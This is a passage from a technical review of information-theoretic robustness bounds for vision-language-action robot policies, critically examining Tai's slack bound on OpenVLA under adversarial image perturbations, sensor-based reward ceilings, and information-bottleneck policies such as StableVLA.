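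Some MINE estimates were clearly wrong but caused no violation. In one group of cells, the estimated robustness term rose from 0.53 nats at ε = 0.05 to 1.12 at ε = 0.5, then fell to 0.57 at ε = 2. Strong Gaussian noise is the same as weak Gaussian noise with more noise added, so the true value cannot rise as ε grows. MINE therefore underestimated the term at ε = 0.05, overestimated it at ε = 0.5, or both.

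Tai ran a further simulation to measure how much of the budget a policy can use. The policies multiply the expert's rule by a gain between 1 and 30, add a little noise and round each action coordinate to 32 values. For each of 216 combinations of task, perturbation strength and seed, Tai kept the best of 12 variants. The median share of the budget used was between 41% and 52%, depending on ε, and the highest was 93.4%. Only six of the 216 reached 80%.

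Policies with more inputs than action coordinates never used more than half of the budget. If each input has variance 1 and ε is 0.05, each input adds 3.0 nats to the channel term, so 16 inputs add 48. Two action coordinates with 32 values each can carry at most 6.9 nats. Capability and robustness can therefore reach at most 6.9 nats each, which together is 25% of a budget of 54.9 nats. OpenVLA is a far more extreme case, since it takes in tens of thousands of colour values and outputs seven tokens.

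The 93.4% result comes from the opposite case, with two inputs and seven action coordinates, and it may be too high. Tai does not explain how the estimates for the seven coordinates were combined. A joint histogram would have 32⁷ cells, about 34 billion, for 100,000 samples, so Tai probably added up separate estimates. Before rounding, each coordinate can share up to 3.0 nats of information with its attacked version, so the sum could reach 21 nats, but the two inputs let through at most 6.0 nats in total. Adding up the expert's entropy in the same way would also inflate the budget, so the net error is unclear.

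### What a test without violations can show

Tai reports no violations in 308 cells: the 252 simulated ones, 48 with OpenVLA under PGD, four under Square Attack and four over ten time steps. Because the inequality is proven, a violation would have meant that an estimate was wrong or that the experiment broke one of the proof's assumptions. The lack of violations shows only that no error was large enough to reverse the inequality.

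The inequality held in each of another 174 simulated cells with up to 256 dimensions, even though at 256 dimensions MINE was off by 93% and InfoNCE by 92% in one of the two test settings. Tai explains that these estimators err on the low side, which makes the measured slack larger. Tai takes the result as evidence that the bound survives estimation error, but a program that always returned zero for both terms would also pass.

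For OpenVLA, the histogram estimates could not have produced a violation whatever the robot did. With 256 bins for each of seven coordinates, the capability estimate cannot exceed 38.8 nats, and with 16 bins the robustness estimate cannot exceed 19.4, apart from small corrections. Their sum can therefore reach only about 58 nats, while the smallest average budget in the experiment was 2,914.

### Slack for OpenVLA

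The 48 cells combine four LIBERO suites, four attack budgets and three random seeds. These are the averages over suites and seeds, in nats, with the channel term computed from pixels:

| ε | Budget | Capability term | Robustness term | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 5,996 | 6.53 | 1.24 | 5,988 |
| 4/255 | 4,959 | 6.53 | 1.31 | 4,951 |
| 8/255 | 3,927 | 6.53 | 1.29 | 3,919 |
| 16/255 | 2,914 | 6.53 | 1.30 | 2,906 |

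The slack falls by about 3,080 nats from the weakest attack to the strongest, while the sum of measured capability and robustness changes by less than 0.1 nats. Replacing OpenVLA with the best possible policy for its action format would reduce the slack by at most about 70 nats, because capability plus robustness cannot exceed 77.6 nats in that format. That reduction is small compared with the standard deviation of about 250 nats between cells at the same attack budget.

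Using the encoder's features instead of pixels makes the slack much smaller. At 8/255, the figures for each suite are as follows:

| Suite | Expert's entropy | Encoder term | Capability term | Robustness term | Slack | Slack with the 38.8-nat action limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 26.77 | 87.1 | 7.54 | 1.37 | 105.0 | 56.7 |
| Object | 25.32 | 60.9 | 6.85 | 1.50 | 77.9 | 55.8 |
| Goal | 26.58 | 80.0 | 9.04 | 1.43 | 96.1 | 54.9 |
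| Long | 26.11 | 115.6 | 2.68 | 0.88 | 138.1 | 61.4 |

The last column replaces the encoder term, which is not a proven upper limit, with the limit obtained by counting action tokens. The slack on Long is 77% larger than on Object with the encoder term, but only 10% larger with the action-token limit. So most of the difference in slack between suites comes from the encoder term rather than from the policies' behavior.

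Tai describes the encoder bound as informative because capability already uses 5–9% of this smaller budget. That range assumes a capability of about 7.5 nats on every suite. With each suite's own estimate, the share ranges from 1.9% on Long to 8.5% on Goal.

With the action limit, the 56.7-nat slack on Spatial consists of 19.2 nats of missing capability and 37.4 nats of missing robustness. These figures still depend on the estimator, and using MINE's near-zero estimates would raise the total to about 65 nats.

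### Ten steps and other policies

Tai tested the bound over ten time steps by summing both sides across the steps, using 30 recorded demonstrations per suite. The measured total ranged from 12.9 nats on Long to 107.2 on Goal, while the budgets ranged from 36,300 to 42,500. The budget is therefore about 345 times the measured total on Goal and 3,300 times on Long, which is a smaller gap than the four orders of magnitude Tai reports.

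The slack over ten steps was almost ten times the slack for one step. This follows from adding ten nearly equal channel terms and is weak evidence of how errors build up. The frames came from recordings, so a wrong action at one step could not change the image at the next. Each step's estimate also uses only 30 pairs of actions. On Long, the ten-step total is about a third of ten times the single-step estimate.

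The comparison with OpenVLA-OFT and SmolVLA tests only the inequality I(A; Ã) ≤ H(A), which is separate from Theorem 1. Tai acknowledges this, but the caption of the results table presents the inequality as Theorem 1. The inequality held in all 144 cells, with a gap of 6.0 to 19.3 nats.

The histogram method practically guarantees this result. The observed frequencies in a histogram form a probability distribution, so the inequality holds exactly for them, whatever the policy does. Tai uses 16 bins for the shared information and 256 for the entropy. If the finer bins subdivide the coarser ones, this difference in bin counts widens the gap, and the bias corrections are too small to close it.

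Tai proposes the ratio of these two numbers as a robustness score for comparing policies with different action formats. At 8/255 on Spatial, the score is 18% for OpenVLA and 10% for both OpenVLA-OFT and SmolVLA. The difference in bin counts distorts the ratio. A policy that spread its actions evenly and never reacted to the attack would have 2.77 nats of shared information per coordinate and 5.55 nats of entropy, so with enough samples it would score 50% instead of 100%. A policy whose actions fall into only a few widely separated bins can score 100%, because the two numbers can then be equal.

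Tai attributes the higher entropies of OpenVLA-OFT and SmolVLA (18 to 21 nats, against 7.54 for OpenVLA) to a finer range of actions, not better policies, and adds that the three models succeed about equally often on LIBERO. The claim of equal success is wrong for two of them, since *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* reports average success rates of 76.5% for OpenVLA and 97.1% for OpenVLA-OFT.

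### Slack and task success

Tai also ran OpenVLA in the LIBERO simulator to see whether slack is related to success. Each cell has six episodes, made up of two starting positions for each of three tasks. On Spatial, with PGD attacks of increasing strength, the results were:

| ε | Successful episodes | 95% interval for the success rate | Robustness term | Encoder slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 5 of 6 | 44–97% | 1.26 | 206.3 |
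| 4/255 | 4 of 6 | 30–90% | 1.35 | 152.2 |
| 8/255 | 2 of 6 | 10–70% | 1.37 | 105.0 |
| 16/255 | 0 of 6 | 0–39% | 1.46 | 76.1 |

The Wilson intervals, a standard way to express the uncertainty of a measured proportion, are wide, but the overall decline is probably real. If the strongest and weakest attacks were equally harmful, all five successes would occur under the weakest attack less than 1% of the time.

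Slack and success fall together here, with a correlation of +0.96. But slack predicts success no better than the attack budget ε, which is known before any measurement and has a correlation of −0.98 with success. The robustness term has a correlation of −0.95 with success and is highest where the robot always fails.

Tai then compares all four suites with and without an attack at 8/255. The attack reduced success from 100% to 33% on Spatial, 50% to 0% on Object, 83% to 33% on Goal, and 83% to 0% on Long. Tai reports a slack of 16 to 23 nats without an attack and 78 to 138 with one. Over these eight cases, the correlation between slack and success changes sign, to −0.84, and Tai concludes that slack separates safe conditions from compromised ones.

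The low values without an attack come from leaving out the channel term. On Spatial, Tai's figure is

26.77 − 7.54 − 1.37 = 17.9 nats,

which is the expert's entropy minus capability and the robustness term measured under attack. The other three values follow the same pattern. But when there is no perturbation, the perturbed image is the clean image, and the two share as much information as they possibly can. The channel term should therefore be at its largest, and the Gaussian formula makes it infinite when the noise is zero. Tai's simulations do treat it this way, with a slack of about 352 nats at ε = 0, more than at any other perturbation strength.

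For the cells without an attack, a rough correction is to use each suite's encoder slack at 2/255, the weakest attack Tai measured. This gives about 206, 174, 199 and 250 nats, and the correlation over the same eight cells becomes +0.84.

The original correlation of −0.84 between slack and success is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the eight cells form two groups, attacked and unattacked. Group membership alone has a correlation of −0.87 with success. Among the four attacked cells, the correlation between slack and success is −0.17.

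Six episodes are also too few to estimate OpenVLA's success rate without an attack. Tai found 50% success on Object and 83% on Long, but *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* reports 88.4% on Object and 53.7% on Long. Tai's three tasks per suite may be unusually hard or easy. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) measured 85.6% success for OpenVLA over 250 episodes on Spatial, with a 95% interval of 80.7% to 89.4%. An accidental second run of the same set-up gave 83.6%.

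Larger studies of attacks do not directly fill this gap. Tai cites *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) for the claim that PGD at 16/255 cuts OpenVLA's success from 95% to under 5%. But the attack in that paper places a small, colourful patch in the camera's view. A patch can change the pixels it covers by far more than 16 levels but leaves the rest of the image unchanged, so its effect does not show what a faint change to every pixel would do. The 95% is also higher than the published success rate on any of the four suites.

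Rewording an instruction can sharply reduce success without changing the budget. When Li and colleagues paraphrased the instructions OpenVLA had seen in training, its success on Spatial fell from 85.6% to 47.6%. A paraphrase that keeps the meaning still identifies which of the ten tasks the robot should do, so the instruction's contribution to the channel term stays at its maximum of 2.3 nats. One of the researchers judged that 78 of the 240 paraphrases had changed the task, but the loss on the rest was within the uncertainty of the original estimate.

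### Defences

Tai compared undefended OpenVLA with four defences on Spatial. Three of them filter the attacked image before the policy sees it: JPEG compression, a slight blur, and rounding each colour to eight levels. The remaining one, adversarial fine-tuning, adjusts the last four layers of the language model for 5,000 training steps on attacked images. At 8/255, Tai reports:

| Defence | Encoder term | Robustness term | Encoder slack |
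|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 1.37 | 105.0 |
| JPEG compression | 155.6 | 1.26 | 173.6 |
| Blur | 121.6 | 1.22 | 139.6 |
| Eight colour levels | 101.4 | 1.25 | 119.4 |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 86.5 | 0.16 | 105.6 |

JPEG compression has the largest slack because it removes much of the perturbation, which raises the encoder term. Tai says a low slack means a policy is close to the best trade-off, but by that standard JPEG compression is the worst of the five defences. Tai therefore advises against ranking defences by encoder slack alone.

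Rounding colours has the opposite effect under weak attacks. Rounding to eight levels can shift a colour value by up to 18 of the 255 steps, while an attack at 2/255 can shift it by at most 2. The rounding probably disturbs the features more than the attack does, and the encoder term falls from 188.5 to 131.3 nats.

Adversarial fine-tuning hardly changes the encoder term because it does not modify the encoder. The term differs by at most 8.7%, because PGD finds different perturbations for the retrained policy. The robustness term falls to between 0.08 and 0.21 nats across the four attack budgets, but this drop alone does not show whether the policy became more stable.

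Two other figures add to the doubt about the fine-tuned policy. Tai lists its capability as 7.54 nats, the same as for undefended OpenVLA, although fine-tuning changed its weights. Its final training loss on clean images was 3.8 nats, but Tai does not say whether this is the average per token or the total for seven tokens. If it is the average, the policy typically gave the demonstrated token a probability of about 2%, which would mean very poor imitation. If it is the total, the probability was about 58%.

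None of these defences was run in the simulator, so the comparison does not show whether any of them helps the robot finish its task. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) measured task failure for a defence that fine-tunes OpenVLA's vision encoder on attacked images. With a patch of random noise in the camera image, the average failure rate over the four LIBERO suites was 39.2% for the original policy and 16.0% after fine-tuning. A random patch is a much weaker attack than one designed to mislead the robot, but interpreting the failure rate does not require knowing the channel term.

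### Tai's case for slack as a diagnostic

Tai justifies slack by arguing that a robustness score is hard to interpret without knowing what was possible. Two policies with a robustness term of 2 nats are not equally good if one is 0.1 nats below its budget and the other is 3 nats below. This comparison makes sense when the budget is close to what a policy can achieve. But for OpenVLA, JPEG compression raises the slack by 68.6 nats at 8/255, and 68.5 of those nats come from the encoder term.

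Rewarding defences for closing the slack could also favour useless policies. Suppose a defence replaces every image, clean or attacked, with the same grey frame. The encoder term drops to zero. Even if capability and robustness also drop to zero, the slack on Spatial is only the expert's entropy, 26.8 nats, which is 75% less than OpenVLA's slack.

Tai also argues that a small measured slack can be trusted because estimation errors tend to make slack look larger. This is true of MINE, but the histogram can overestimate both measured terms, and PCA on 200 images can underestimate the encoder term. Both errors make the slack look smaller.

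Another proposed use is to find out where a defence acts. According to Tai, input filters shift the encoder term strongly, while changes to the language model barely move it. JPEG compression does stand out, shifting the term by 41 to 101 nats on Spatial. But the blur changes it by only 4.5% at 2/255 and colour rounding by 4.4% at 4/255, both less than the 8.7% that fine-tuning the language model reaches at 16/255. The method also requires access to the encoder's features, and someone with that access could usually check directly which part of the system had changed.

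The last use is a check before deployment that takes about five minutes. An engineer adds 200 random perturbations to images, measures how far they move the encoder's features and puts the result into the Gaussian formula. The check needs no expert actions or attacks. Random perturbations usually move features much less than PGD does, so the formula gives a higher ceiling than it would under a real attack, although Tai calls the result a worst-case audit. A high ceiling is no reason to trust the policy, because a fragile policy can have one too. If the ceiling were a valid upper limit, a low one would be a useful warning, since it would prove that no action head on that encoder could keep its actions closely tied to the clean ones.

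## Limits on reward set by what a sensor reveals

*Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control* (Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli, 2022) gives an upper bound on the average reward that any policy can achieve for a given task and sensor. The bound is in units of reward, whereas slack in nats does not show how much worse a robot will do at its task. The paper considers ordinary sensor noise, with no attacker.

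The state s describes the robot and its surroundings, and the sensor produces each observation o with a known probability that depends on s. The policy chooses an action from o and receives a reward between 0 and 1. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average reward is the success rate.

### The one-step ceiling

The ceiling depends on two numbers. One is the open-loop reward R⊥, the best average reward from a fixed action chosen without looking at the sensor. The other is I(o; s), the mutual information between observation and state. Let D(p‖q) be the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities p and q, and let D⁻¹(q | c) be the largest p for which D(p‖q) ≤ c. The ceiling is

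R ≤ D⁻¹(R⊥ | I(o; s)).

Majumdar and colleagues call the right-hand side the task-relevant information potential of the sensor. It is measured in units of reward, despite its name. It rises with the information in the sensor, and also with R⊥, because a robot needs little sensing for a task it can do well blind.

With a reward of 1 for the correct move, a robot without the 90% sensor earns 0.5 on average. The sensor supplies 0.37 nats of information. Since D(0.9‖0.5) is also 0.37 nats, the ceiling on expected reward is 0.9, which is exactly what a policy that follows the sensor earns.

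The proof compares the real world with an imaginary one in which observations come from a fixed distribution Q, whatever the state. Let a policy earn R in the real world and R̃ in the imaginary one. An average reward between 0 and 1 can be treated as the probability that a coin lands heads, so the data processing rule for KL divergence applies:

D(R‖R̃) ≤ average over states of the KL divergence of the sensor's distribution from Q.

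The right-hand side is smallest when Q is the overall distribution of observations, and it then equals I(o; s). In the imaginary world the observation is useless, so R̃ is at most R⊥. Replacing R̃ with R⊥ can only increase the largest permitted R, so the result is still a ceiling on R.

This sharpens the generalised Fano inequality, which extends ordinary Fano from wrong guesses to other kinds of loss. *On Bayes Risk Lower Bounds* (2014) proved it for losses of 0 or 1, and *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) for any loss between 0 and 1. In terms of reward it reads

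R ≤ [I(o; s) + ln(2 − R⊥)] / ln(1/R⊥).

The older formula for the reward ceiling follows from D(R‖R⊥) ≤ I(o; s) by replacing some terms with their largest possible values. For the 90% sensor it gives 1.12, which is useless because no reward exceeds 1. Majumdar and colleagues instead solve numerically for the largest p that satisfies D(p‖R⊥) ≤ I(o; s), so their ceiling is never looser. They print the older formula for comparison, but with 1 − R⊥ in place of R⊥. With an uninformative sensor and an open-loop reward R⊥ of 0.9, the misprinted formula would give a ceiling of 0.28, below the 0.9 that a robot earns without sensing.

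Total variation distance can replace KL divergence. The ceiling is then R⊥ plus the average distance between the sensor's distribution in each state and the best Q. For the 90% sensor this is 0.5 + 0.4, again 0.9.

With KL divergence, the ceiling reaches 1 when I(o; s) ≥ ln(1/R⊥). If a blind robot succeeds 1% of the time, this threshold is 4.6 nats, the information needed to tell apart 100 equally likely scenes. A clear camera image usually reveals more than that, so the ceiling would not limit the reward of most robots with working cameras.

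### Many steps

Over T steps, Majumdar and colleagues work backwards. Let Bₜ be the ceiling on the total reward from step t onwards, after a fixed sequence of earlier actions. Then

Bₜ = (T − t) · D⁻¹(Mₜ/(T − t) | I(oₜ; sₜ)),

where Mₜ is the largest value, over the next action, of that step's expected reward plus Bₜ₊₁. The formula treats everything still to come as one reward, which the division by T − t rescales to lie between 0 and 1. The argument about an imaginary world then limits how much the current observation can add to a robot that must choose its next action without it. Later observations have already had their effect in Bₜ₊₁.

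Working backward from the last step to step 0 gives an upper bound on the reward for the whole episode. Stopping early and assuming the maximum reward for the remaining steps sometimes gives a tighter bound, so Majumdar and colleagues try every stopping point.

The method must go through every sequence of actions. This takes 31 evaluations for two actions and five steps, but OpenVLA has about 7 × 10¹⁶ possible actions at a single step.

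### The ceiling beside actual policies

Majumdar and colleagues tested the method on three problems. The table includes the values they state numerically (3.5, 3.425, 0.79 and 0.86) and others that follow from their published set-ups.

| Problem and maximum reward | Sensor | Ceiling | Reward of a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, one move (1) | Correct 60% of the time | 0.92 | 0.66, the best possible |
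| Lava, five steps (5) | Uninformative | 3.5 | 3.425, the best possible |
| Lava, five steps (5) | Perfect | 5 | 4.1, the best possible |
| Falling ball, five steps (5) | Noise scale 1 | about 4.6 | 1.9, standing still |
| Obstacles, one choice (1) | Depth along 5 rays | 0.79 | 0.86, but with 50 rays |

In the lava problem, five cells lie in a row, with the goal in cell 3 and lava in cell 5. The robot starts in one of cells 1 to 4 with equal probability and moves left or right. It stays in the goal or the lava once it gets there, and a wall stops it from moving left out of cell 1. A step in the goal earns 1, a step in the lava 0 and any other step 0.1. The sensor reports the correct cell with a fixed probability and otherwise reports one of the other four at random.

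The limit on reward can be calculated by hand when the robot makes a single move and receives the reward of the cell where it lands. Moving left from cells 1, 2, 3 and 4 leads to cells 1, 1, 3 and 3, for an average reward of 0.55. Moving right leads to cells 2, 3, 3 and 5, for an average of 0.525. The open-loop reward is the larger of the two, 0.55. A sensor that is right 60% of the time gives 0.345 nats of information, and D(0.924‖0.55) is also 0.345, so the average reward with this sensor can be at most about 0.92.

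The best policy moves right when the sensor reports cell 2 and left otherwise, which earns 0.66. Even a perfect sensor would allow only 0.775, because a robot in cell 1 cannot reach the goal in one move. The ceiling is higher because its formula uses only the open-loop reward and the amount of information, and the information could raise the reward more in another task where both numbers are the same.

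In a five-step run, a blind robot can always reach the goal by going left, right, right. Its average rewards at each step are 0.325, 0.55, 0.55, 1 and 1, which total 3.425. With an uninformative sensor the mutual information is zero, so D⁻¹ returns its first argument and the backward calculation gives exactly 3.425. The published value of 3.5 probably comes from rounding or an approximate solver. With a perfect sensor the best total is 4.1, but the upper bound is 5, whichever divergence is used.

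For sensors between these extremes, Majumdar and colleagues plotted the upper bounds on reward against the exact optimum. Of the standard bounds, total variation gave the tightest for inaccurate sensors, and Neyman's χ² divergence gave the tightest for more accurate ones. Computing a bound took about 0.2 seconds, compared with 20 seconds for the exact solution.

In the ball-catching task, the robot moves along the ground at up to 0.4 m/s to get under a ball whose sideways speed is random, with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s. The reward is 1 directly under the ball and falls to zero half a metre away. The policy is a controller that plans ahead using a model of the ball's motion and a Kalman filter, which combines successive noisy readings into one estimate.

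The controller's reward stayed below the ceiling at every noise level and fell as the noise grew. With a noiseless sensor, the controller earned more than the ceiling for noise scale 1, which proves that the sensor with that much noise is worse for this task. The margin is small. If each reward is counted after the move, the published parameters give a ceiling of about 4.6 at that noise level, and a perfect sensor would allow about 4.7.

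The ceiling on reward is this high partly because the calculation assumes that the robot has not reacted to anything it saw. At noise scale 1, the first observation supplies only 0.04 nats of information about the ball. The fifth supplies 0.73 nats, because by then the ball may be far away and even a poor sensor can tell which side it is on. A robot that had kept up with the ball would learn less from the same sensor.

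In the obstacle-avoidance task, the robot faces six randomly placed cylinders and reads a noisy depth sensor. A small neural network trained on 5,000 scenes then picks one of ten fixed paths. The reward is the probability of not colliding.

Majumdar and colleagues knew the sensor model, so they could estimate an upper limit on the mutual information from samples, which is impossible for an unknown distribution. The resulting ceilings on reward hold with 95% confidence. Any policy that uses the 5-ray sensor must collide in at least 21% of scenes, while the network with 50 rays collided in about 14%. The network also earned more reward with 0.1 m of depth noise than the ceiling for 0.4 m allows, and more with a 1.5 m range than the ceiling for 0.9 m allows. These comparisons show that one sensor is better than another for the task, but not how close a policy comes to the ceiling for its own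 sensor.

### The Gibbs variational bound

Pacelli and Theodorou (2026), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Control via the Gibbs Variational Principle*, replace the single number R⊥ with the whole distribution of outcomes under open-loop control. They use costs instead of rewards, so their result is a floor: no controller can have a lower average cost. For any β > 0 and any controller,

average cost ≥ min over u of F(u) − I/β, with F(u) = −(1/β) ln E[e^(−β · cost of u)].

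Here u is a sequence of control inputs fixed in advance, and I is an upper bound on the total information the sensor can supply over all steps of the episode. Optimizing over β gives the tightest lower bound.

The proof uses the same imaginary world, in which observations are unrelated to the state and every controller is effectively open-loop. By the Gibbs variational principle, changing the distribution of outcomes can lower the average cost below F by at most the KL divergence between the two distributions, divided by β. Here that divergence is the information the sensor supplies.

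For the 90% sensor, with a cost of 1 for a wrong move, the best choice of β is ln 9, about 2.2. The floor on cost is then 0.1, which matches the reward ceiling of 0.9. Pacelli and Theodorou describe the earlier bound as the special case in which the cost is 0 or 1 and β goes to infinity. In this example, that limit gives a floor of zero, and the two bounds agree at β = ln 9 instead.

When costs take other values, the new bound can be tighter. For the single move in the lava problem, it lowers the upper bound on reward from 0.92 to 0.90, still well above the best achievable reward, 0.66. For one step and the same mutual information, it can never be looser, because e^(−βc) is convex in the cost c. Pacelli and Theodorou claim this in general, but they do not compute the older bound alongside the new one or repeat the three earlier examples. The two methods also measure information differently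 over many steps.

The larger improvement comes from a tighter limit on the information. A good controller keeps the state close to its target, so the sensor has less left to reveal. Pacelli and Theodorou turn this into an equation. Achieving cost J limits the spread of the state, which limits the information to some I(J), and that limit implies a lower bound on the cost. If this bound is above J, no controller can achieve J. The lowest cost that passes this test is the new lower bound, and it is always higher than the one computed from open-loop information.

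They tested it on two problems that the earlier method could not handle as stated, because the controls are continuous:

- **A linear system with Gaussian noise**, whose optimal cost is known exactly. The floor is over half of the optimal cost when the sensor noise has a standard deviation of about 2, and over 80% at about 10. But the uncontrolled state has a standard deviation of only 0.32, so these are very poor sensors. By the standard formulas, feedback lowers the cost by about 15% at a noise of 2 and by less than 1% at 10.
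- **A car steering along a figure of eight**, with a sensor that shows position but not heading. At a sensor noise of 0.1, the floor is about 10% of the cost of the controller they built. The best possible cost could be anywhere between. With open-loop information the floor is negative, and so useless.

The lower bound for the car isn't fully proven, because the calculation relies on 50,000 simulated runs and on a curvature constant estimated from samples. Pacelli and Theodorou leave a rigorous treatment of the resulting errors to later work.

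### Noise and attacks

Sensor noise affects both bounds through the mutual information, which independent noise can only reduce. For the 90% sensor, the faulty wire that cuts the information to 0.22 nats also lowers the ceiling on reward from 0.90 to 0.82. With enough noise, the ceiling falls to the open-loop reward.

*Finite Reliability Representations* (2026) proves a related limit for a single Gaussian observation. When a wrong action incurs at least a fixed loss, sensor noise causes some loss that no decision rule can avoid, however complex. The paper also gives a parallel result for noise in the motor commands, which Tai's bound leaves out.

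These limits assume that the noise follows a known distribution and does not depend on the policy, whereas an attack such as PGD targets one particular policy. Suppose the attacker flips every reading of the 90% sensor. The flipped sensor still supplies 0.37 nats, so the ceiling stays at 0.9, and a policy built for the flipped sensor could reach it by reversing each reading. But the reward of a policy trained on the normal sensor drops to 0.1, and the ceiling, though still correct, does not reflect that drop.

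The ceiling can be adapted to limit what is achievable under attack. To handle sensors that are not known exactly, Majumdar and colleagues suggest searching a family of sensor models for the one with the lowest ceiling. If an attacker may flip any share of the readings, flipping half is the worst case because it leaves no information, and no policy can then guarantee more than 0.5.

A limit on reward could also serve as a robustness certificate if it is applied to an attacker, whose reward is the harm it does and whose sensor is whatever it can observe of the robot's actions. If those observations reveal little about the robot's internal state, the limit bounds the harm. This could protect a robot from an opponent that has to guess its next move, but not from an attacker who has the camera image and the network's weights, since that attacker can compute what a deterministic policy will do.

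## Policies trained to take less information from their input

The upper bounds on reward rise with the information a sensor supplies, but a policy that uses more of its input can also fail in more ways when that input changes. Some researchers therefore train policies to discard information the task does not need, and a few also prove a theorem about limiting the information a policy uses.

### The information bottleneck objective

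An information bottleneck is a representation Z that sits between the input X and a target Y, which for a robot is the expert's action. Training minimises

I(X; Z) − β I(Z; Y).

The first term penalises all the information Z keeps about the input, and the second rewards information that helps predict the action. The weight β sets the balance between them.

Suppose an image shows a marker that indicates whether to move left or right and a wall in one of eight colours, with all 16 combinations equally likely. A representation that copies the image keeps 2.77 nats, of which only 0.69 help to predict the move. One that keeps only the marker has 0.69 nats, all of which help. The marker-only representation always scores better than the copy, and it scores better than discarding the whole image when β, the weight on predictive information, is above 1. A policy that acts on the marker-only representation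 makes the same move whatever the wall's colour, although a change to the marker can still mislead it.

This objective works against Tai's robustness term. If a policy acts only on Z, the mutual information between its clean and attacked actions is at most I(X; Z), so a tighter bottleneck lowers the upper bound on that term.

### StableVLA's gated projector

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (*StableVLA*, 2026) apply the idea to the projector, the layer between the vision encoder and the language model. They compared a policy's features on clean and corrupted images at each stage and found that much of the damage appeared in the projector. They start from VLA-Adapter, a policy with 0.5 billion parameters.

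The encoder produces a table of numbers with one row per image patch and one column per feature, or channel. The new projector processes it as follows:

1. For each pair of channels, it multiplies their values patch by patch, after a learned transformation of one of them, and adds up the products. The sum is large when the two channels rise and fall together across the image.
2. A sigmoid function turns each sum, multiplied by a learned factor, into a gate between 0 and 1.
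3. A small network transforms the features, and each output channel is a sum of the transformed channels weighted by their gates.

Random noise in one channel should be unrelated to the other channels, so Fu and colleagues expect its gates to be near zero. But unrelated channels give sums near zero, which the sigmoid turns into gates near 0.5. Their derivation includes an offset that could lower these gates, but the formula for the layer omits it.

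The design keeps the ordinary projector because the gates alone lose fine spatial detail. The final output is the ordinary projector's output plus about 0.29 times the gated path's output. For three of the four LIBERO suites, training randomly switches off the ordinary path 30–40% of the time so that the policy learns to use the gated one.

### What the derivation assumes

The derivation treats each channel as a data point and groups similar channels. The standard bottleneck algorithm alternates between assigning points to groups and recomputing each group's centre. A channel's weight in a group falls exponentially with β times the KL divergence between their distributions.

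Fu and colleagues assume that each channel has a Gaussian distribution of vanishing width around its own values, and that the groups are Gaussian with the same covariance and have centres of the same normalised length. The divergence then reduces to a squared distance, and the assignment weight depends only on a product of the channel and the centre, which is what an attention layer computes. If each channel must belong to exactly one group, the weights take the softmax form and add up to 1. If each channel joins or stays out of each group independently, they take the sigmoid form.

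The target in this derivation is each channel's own values, not the robot's action, so the algorithm groups similar channels whether or not the task needs them. The standard algorithm gives the softmax form, and its assignment rule has to be changed to get the sigmoid form. The softmax version averaged 62.8% success on corrupted LIBERO images, compared with 79.1% for the sigmoid version. This shows only that the sigmoid layer works better, although Fu and colleagues interpret it as confirming their assumption that the groups are independent.

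A gate also doesn't necessarily remove information. If it multiplies a channel by 0.01, a later layer can multiply by 100 and recover the original value. Shrinking a noisy channel may well make the policy more stable, but mutual information does not depend on the signal's scale.

### StableVLA's results

The simulated tests use 18 or 19 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, at severities up to 5. None of them appeared in training. Success rates in per cent, averaged over the corruptions at severity 5, were:

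| Suite | VLA-Adapter | StableVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 58.5 | 82.0 | 72.1 | 62.4 |
| Object | 29.3 | 70.2 | 52.8 | 76.4 |
| Goal | 47.3 | 71.9 | 70.3 | 64.2 |
| Long | 26.2 | 45.3 | 40.3 | 47.7 |

On clean images, StableVLA and VLA-Adapter differ by at most two percentage points. StableVLA's gain on corrupted images is large, but the gate may not account for all of it, because Fu and colleagues chose the switch-off rate separately for each suite, while the VLA-Adapter results come from its published checkpoints.

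Some near-total failures don't show in the averages. On the Object suite at severity 5, Gaussian noise reduced VLA-Adapter's success rate to 0% and StableVLA's to 64.8%, but Gaussian blur left StableVLA at 2.4%. By contrast, on CALVIN, a benchmark that counts how many of five consecutive tasks a robot completes, StableVLA at severity 3 completed fewer tasks than VLA-Adapter under all four kinds of random noise (2.02 against 2.35 for Gaussian noise) and more under Gaussian blur (2.18 against 0.76). The CALVIN results are hard to reconcile with an explanation based on filtering out noise.

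On a physical two-armed robot, Fu and colleagues added digital noise or blur to the images, smeared oil on the lens or put a plastic cover over it. They ran ten trials per setting and reported how far success fell from its clean level. StableVLA had the smallest fall on all four tasks, but it also started lower than π0.5. Adding the average change to the clean rate gives the success rate under corruption:

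| Task | π0.5, clean / corrupted | VLA-Adapter, clean / corrupted | StableVLA, clean / corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 100% / 70% | 80% / 31% | 80% / 63% |
| Throw a ball | 80% / 44% | 60% / 22% | 60% / 42% |
| Pour water | 70% / 40% | 40% / 15% | 40% / 28% |
| Pack a doll | 80% / 38% | 50% / 18% | 60% / 46% |

StableVLA beats VLA-Adapter on all four tasks under corruption, but π0.5 succeeds more often than StableVLA on three of them. Fu and colleagues do not prove a bound on how much a changed image can alter the robot's actions, and they test standard corruptions, not attacks designed against the policy.

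### A token limit and a variational bottleneck

*Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents CoRP, a policy with 48.9 million parameters, and compares two ways of restricting a policy's visual input. One compresses each camera's 256 patch tokens into 48, and the instruction influences which details the 48 tokens encode.

The other is a variational bottleneck, which replaces I(X; Z) with an upper bound that is easy to compute. It makes Z random and penalises the average KL divergence between Z's distribution for each image and a standard Gaussian. The bound can be loose. If one number in Z has a mean of +2 or −2 depending on the marker, and noise of standard deviation 0.5, the penalty is 2.3 nats, but the number carries at most 0.69 nats of information.

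Average success on LIBERO was:

| | No variational penalty | With variational penalty |
|---|---|---|
| All 256 tokens | 83.2% | 77.8% |
| 48 tokens | 97.0% | 75.9% |

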